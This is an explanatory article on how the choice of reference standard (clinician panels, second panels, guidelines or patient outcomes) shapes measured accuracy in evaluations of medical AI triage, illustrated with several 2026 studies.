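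Partial credit uses every reading and every vote, but a score needs to be reported with the highest score possible. On the Sentinel readings that maximum is 78.7%, because no single answer can match every clinician when they disagree. A reader who saw only the agent's 62.1% might think the agent was wrong more than a third of the time. The maximum is slightly too high for a clinician from outside the panel, because small panels overstate how much clinicians agree.

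Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results by level of agreement whenever experts' own scores are low, along with the number of cases and raters at each level. This needs no new ratings if each case already has several. For Sentinel, it would have shown that the agent disagreed with 38 unanimous readings, which are the obvious ones to review first. However, the most important groups can be small. Only 8 of the 24 Sentinel emergencies were unanimous, and although the agent found all 8, that is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 63%. A report limited to unanimous cases would also have left out the other 16 emergencies.

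Whichever method researchers choose, they need to score clinicians the same way as the AI, comparing each clinician with colleagues' votes and excluding the clinician's own. If matching either of the other two clinicians' triage levels counts as correct, the Sentinel clinicians score 76.5% and the agent 79.2%.

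## Errors the panel shares, and checks from outside it

When every clinician on the panel makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to show researchers that the case needs a second look. The reference standard is wrong, and an AI that gets the case right is scored as wrong. Researchers can find these mistakes only with evidence from outside the panel, such as a second panel with better information, a guideline, or a record of what happened to the patient.

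### A mistake that every voter makes

Suppose a panel rates 1,000 readings, of which 100 are true emergencies. Every member misses the same 20 emergencies, perhaps because none of them recognises a slow build-up of fluid after a hospital stay. They rate everything else correctly, so the reference standard contains 80 emergencies. The table shows how three AIs score against this standard. None of the AIs calls a harmless reading an emergency.

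| AI | True emergencies found | Sensitivity against the vote | False alarms against the vote | Positive predictive value against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every emergency | 100 | 100% | 20 | 80% |
| Misses the same 20 as the panel | 80 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Misses 20 others | 80 | 75% | 20 | 75% |

The AI that shares the panel's blind spot gets a perfect score, higher than the AI that finds every emergency. The AIs in the last two rows are equally good, but one looks flawless and the other mediocre.

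No way of counting the votes corrects an error that every clinician makes. If they all choose the same wrong level, the majority, the median and the highest vote all give that level. Weighting the raters, leaving one out or comparing them in pairs doesn't help, because the clinicians still agree with one another on all 1,000 readings, while the perfect AI agrees with them on 980.

Partial blind spots are easier to detect. If each of three clinicians independently catches 30% of the difficult emergencies, 66% are caught by at least one of them, so the highest-level rule would recover about 13 of the 20. The majority vote would recover about four, fewer than the six one clinician would find alone.

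Researchers can also check an AI's false alarms for a common feature. If most of them concern patients who have just left hospital, the panel may have overlooked a real danger, or the AI may tend to overestimate the risk to such patients. Researchers can't tell which from the ratings alone.

### The information gap in the Sentinel study

The Sentinel clinicians could easily have made the same mistakes, because they all worked quickly from the same kind of prepared summary. Kim and colleagues point out that the clinicians' median times of 7 to 28 seconds don't include the time spent finding the information. The agent found the information itself, using its tools about 10 times per reading on average, and 14 times for the readings it called emergencies. It checked the patient's medications every time, searched the clinical notes for 62% of readings and opened summaries from other healthcare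 providers for 29%.

Kim and colleagues explain the effect of this difference in two ways. They write that the clinicians had access to the same categories of data as the agent but made less use of them. They also accept that judging a prepared summary is a different task from searching a record, which may account for some of the agent's lead. They list medications among the summary's contents in one place but not in another. All three clinicians could have missed the same fact, either because they weren't given it or because they overlooked it.

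The clearest example is the 87-year-old woman, just out of hospital, whose weight reading the majority rated "not an issue". The agent connected her weight gain with a same-day oxygen level of 90%, below her usual 92% to 96%, and a systolic blood pressure of 135, up from a recent range of 89 to 119. It put the gain at about 12 to 13 pounds, which is correct only if measured from her lowest recent weight. Measured from her highest, the gain was 7 to 9 pounds, which is still a lot in two days.

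Kim and colleagues argue from cases like this that the study overstates the agent's over-triage. The agent may be marked wrong for being more thorough than the majority, a problem they call the "reference standard paradox". This is plausible for some of the 105 readings that the agent rated higher than the vote. In 12 of them, the agent flagged a recent hospital discharge, and in 15 it flagged low oxygen despite extra oxygen at home. Someone reading for 10 seconds could miss either.

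It is less convincing for the largest group, the 25 readings that the agent flagged because of big swings in blood pressure. The clinicians could see those swings on a 30-day chart, so they probably had the same facts and weighed them differently. Kim and colleagues themselves say the agent's few confirmed errors came from flagging normal readings, such as 121/75, because earlier readings had varied.

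By the same argument, if the panel overlooked danger that the agent noticed, it probably also overlooked some that the agent missed, though they do not draw this conclusion. If 22 of the agent's 52 false alarms really needed action within a day, and so did 10 of the 311 readings that both the agent and the majority had judged safe to leave, the agent's positive predictive value would rise from 63.9% to 79.2%, but its sensitivity would fall from 88.5% to 83.8%.

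Researchers could test whether differences in information explain the gap by giving the agent only the clinicians' summaries, and giving a new group of clinicians the facts the agent had retrieved, without its conclusions. If the agent still rated as many readings urgent, its over-triage would come mainly from a low threshold. If the new clinicians' ratings were closer to the agent's, the original panel had probably missed something. Physicians from outside the company, with the full record and time to read it, would provide a better reference standard than either the agent or these clinicians.

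Patients' later health could also help check the panel's ratings. The published counts imply that the agent rated 26 readings as needing action within a day when none of the three clinicians did. The clinicians' ratings would have prompted no follow-up call to these patients, so their health over the next few weeks is less affected by treatment than that of most patients the agent flagged, although some may have received care for other reasons.

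The comparison group would be the 299 readings that neither the agent nor any clinician flagged. Suppose 2% of those patients were admitted to hospital within a week. At that rate, three or more admissions among the 26 would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time, so three would be hard to attribute to chance. One admission would mean little, because at least one would occur by chance about 40% of the time.

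Kim and colleagues plan a prospective study comparing hospital stays and deaths among patients monitored by Sentinel with those among patients from an earlier period. The study could show whether the service helps patients, though care may have improved between the periods for other reasons. It would not show which of the 105 disputed readings the agent rated correctly.

### A second panel

A new panel can reveal an old panel's mistakes but may also make its own. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, an experiment with knee X-rays, shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice of panel and how hard it is to tell which panel is right.

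Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students with no medical training judged whether X-rays of 50 knees showed osteoarthritis. They did so twice, 28 days apart, once on their own and once with an AI that gave its answer after they had given theirs. The researchers deliberately picked images on which the AI was right only 70% of the time, to see how students responded to its mistakes. The AI was trained on other X-rays from the same public collection, using the collection's labels.

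With the AI's help, the students' accuracy against those labels rose from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain. One radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images again without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. Against this panel's grades, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not significant in the main analysis.

The researchers checked whether the AI had learned the collection's mistakes and passed them on to the students, who then earned marks for repeating them. They found no evidence of this. The new panel disagreed with the old label on 28 images. The AI matched the old label on 17 of those (61%), compared with 18 of the other 22 (82%). If it had learned the collection's errors, we would expect it to match the old labels about as often on the disputed images as on the rest.

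The result changed mainly because the main analysis left out 23 of the 50 images, which the panel had placed in a doubtful grade between healthy and diseased. Seeing the AI's answer moved the students 7.7 points closer to the collection's labels on those 23 images, but only 2.5 points closer on the other 27. The main statistical model found no significant benefit on those 27, even with the collection's labels as the standard. The higher starting accuracy of 78.4% also reflects the choice of images. The panel judged 21 of the 27 diseased, so a student who called every knee diseased would have scored 77.8%.

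The AI's apparent benefit was therefore largest on the knees that the panel could not classify. The panel's grades don't show whether the AI steered the students towards the truth on those knees or only towards the collection's conventions. The three panel members agreed only slightly on the five grades (kappa 0.18), and their grades were higher on average than the collection's, so they may have had a lower threshold for disease. On the 27 clear images, the students still made a small gain that was just statistically significant, changing 61 wrong answers to right ones after seeing the AI's answer and 40 right ones to wrong. The experiment had only 50 images and no clinicians among the readers, so the safest conclusion is that the AI's measured benefit depended on the reference standard.

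Two clinicians can also differ when they judge the same answers. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, took conversations in which people asked for health advice, deleted the second half of the last message and gave the rest to four AI models. A good reply would recognise that something was missing and hedge or ask a question. Two independent clinicians judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One accepted 26 (52%) and the other 35 (70%). They disagreed on 13 replies, and only the more lenient clinician accepted 11 of those.

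Afrasyab also had four AI models judge the replies. All four were more lenient than the stricter clinician, accepting between 66% and 84%. GPT-5.5 on its own accepted 17 replies that the stricter clinician had rejected, and requiring approval from at least two of the four models only reduced this to 16. All four models approved 31 replies, of which the stricter clinician rejected 8 and the more lenient clinician rejected 5. The models seem to have shared a leniency that voting could not remove, although 50 replies are a small sample. Cutting messages in half was also a crude way to remove information. Afrasyab judged that 14 of the 33 shortened messages behind these replies could still be answered, so a confident reply was not always a mistake.

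### Guidelines as the standard

A guideline exists before a particular patient is seen and is usually based on evidence from many others. A reference standard based on a guideline therefore depends less on what a few clinicians happened to notice that day.

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They posed 60 written cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as the patient's race and gender. Three physicians among the authors set the correct level for each case from published guidelines, first separately and then by consensus. Their kappa was 0.90, which is very high for triage. But they worked on the same team from the same guidelines, so they could still have made the same mistakes.

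ChatGPT Health chose too low a triage level in 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, or 52%. Articles such as Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reported this finding to the public. But the 64 answers covered only two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and the asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses.

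After the first round of peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department in all 128 answers. In the published peer reviews of Ramaswamy and colleagues, one reviewer still objected that the 16 versions of each case had produced much the same answers, so the tool had not faced 960 separate tests. The table shows how much the headline figure depends on the asthma case.

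| Emergencies included | Answers | Too low | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma and ketoacidosis | 64 | 33 | 51.6% |
| Ketoacidosis only | 32 | 5 | 15.6% |
| All six | 192 | 33 | 17.2% |
| All six except asthma | 160 | 5 | 3.1% |

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of an inhaler. In one version of the case, measurements showed that the patient could breathe out at only 62% of their best rate and had slightly raised carbon dioxide in their blood. Fast breathing usually lowers carbon dioxide during an asthma attack, so a raised level can mean the patient is tiring. The researchers cited two asthma guidelines and treated the case as impending respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health usually recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often mentioning that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

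Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, dispute both this label and the meaning of the 52%. They gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice, and asked for either a single-letter answer or an ordinary written reply. The table shows how often the models rated the urgency of the asthma and ketoacidosis cases too low.

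| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.7% | 35.4% |
| Patient's voice | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The written replies scored badly partly because the scale had no level for "today" between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now". The models often told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a test result was high. Two AI judges had to assign this advice a letter on the scale, and every reply they rated too low was recorded as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all the cases, about 60% of the written replies to the patient's-voice versions gave conditional advice of this kind.

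They also criticise the answer key. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote each case twice, with and without measurements, and kept the same correct level for both. Their justification for sending the asthma patient to the emergency department cites the raised carbon dioxide, weak breathing and low oxygen, none of which appears in the shorter case. The people who set the standard therefore had more information than the AI, which is the reverse of the problem in the Sentinel study. A physician on the Macquarie team also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient.

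If the original three physicians are right about the shorter case, the AI models tend to make the same error, since ChatGPT Health rated it too low in 15 of 16 answers and the other six models did so in 8 of 12 with the original prompt. If the Macquarie physician is right, all three physicians were too cautious. Counting opinions can't show which explanation is correct.

The researchers who ran the replication tested other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so their results can't show that it is safe. Only one physician audited a sample of 24 replies. The researchers also withdrew an earlier version's claim that more natural wording generally fixes AI triage. Their results do show that a 52% miss rate on two scenarios is a poor estimate of how often AI models miss emergencies.

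Guidelines often narrow the choice of triage level without settling it. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, a supplement to the ChatGPT Health study, gives the example of a 45-year-old whose left arm had twice gone numb for 15 minutes, which suggests a brief blockage of blood flow to the brain. British guidance requires a specialist to assess such patients within 24 hours. This rules out waiting at home or seeing a doctor in a few weeks, but the choice between an urgent clinic and the emergency department depends on whether a clinic can see the patient in time. The researchers accepted either answer.

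In another case, a former smoker had passed blood in the urine once. The guidance allowed two weeks for a referral, but the researchers also accepted seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because a patient told to come in a few weeks might never come. This was sensible, but it was their own judgement. Half of the 30 original scenarios had two acceptable triage levels.

Even when a guideline gives a single level, it combines evidence about how often patients deteriorate with a committee's view of how much risk is acceptable. Researchers could test the evidence with follow-up data. For the asthma case, they would need to know how many similar patients get dangerously worse if they wait a day.

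### Outcomes as the standard

Wong and Wong scored the same AI answers for 236 visits to a Hong Kong emergency department against both a panel and patients' outcomes. Their results show how much the two standards can differ. Two senior nurses rated each patient on a five-level scale, seeing only what staff had known at triage, and a third nurse settled disagreements. The study tested the language model DeepSeek-V3 on its own and with a system that retrieved local triage guidelines and similar cases from 3,000 other visits to the same hospital.

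The researchers sorted the 226 of 236 patients who stayed to be seen into three groups by what happened next. Thirteen had signs of life-threatening illness, such as needing emergency surgery or dying in hospital. Another 117 needed substantial treatment, such as intravenous drugs, or admission to hospital. The other 96 needed neither. Whoever assigned these groups did not know the patients' triage levels or the AI's answers. In the table, "serious" means the first two groups combined, and levels 1 to 3 count as urgent.

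| | Same level as the nurse panel | Serious cases rated urgent | Mild cases rated non-urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses who triaged on arrival | – | 117 of 130 (90.0%) | 78 of 96 (81%) |
| Model alone | 54.2% | 122 of 130 (93.8%) | 66 of 96 (69%) |
| Model with retrieval | 80.2% | 124 of 130 (95.4%) | 77 of 96 (80%) |

The model alone looks poor when compared with the panel, because it chose the same level only about half the time. But it caught five more cases with serious outcomes than the nurses who had first triaged the patients, while raising 12 more false alarms. The contrast is partly due to the scoring, since matching one of five levels is harder than dividing patients into two groups.

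Retrieval raised the model's agreement with the panel by 26 points. Measured against patient outcomes, the model with retrieval found two more serious cases and gave 11 fewer false alarms, so some of the improvement was real. But the retrieved cases also showed the model how nurses at this hospital use the scale, which probably explains part of the 26 points. Matching local habits would make the system easier to work with, but not necessarily better at spotting illness.

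Outcomes can reveal patients whose condition everyone underestimated. Thirteen patients whom the nurses had placed in the two least urgent levels later needed substantial treatment or admission, which no vote at triage could have confirmed. But a patient who needs treatment may not need it quickly. For example, a patient with a skin infection might need intravenous antibiotics and still be safe to wait two hours, the hospital's target for the fourth level.

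Staff may also have known a patient's triage level when they decided on a drip or a bed. The most serious outcomes depend less on such decisions, but they were too rare to show a difference between the raters. The nurses and both versions of the AI put all 13 of these cases in the top two levels. Wong and Wong describe both the nurse panel and the outcomes as imperfect proxies for a patient's true urgency.

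Outcomes also can't determine how much weight each kind of mistake should get. Wong and Wong gave two points for each patient who needed substantial treatment or admission but received a non-urgent level, and one point for each mild case rated urgent, so lower scores were better. The nurses scored 44, the model alone 46 and the model with retrieval 31. If each missed patient had counted for three points, the model alone would have scored 54 and the nurses 57. The two tie when a missed patient counts 2.4 times as much as a false alarm, and patient records can't show whether the right weight is higher or lower than that.
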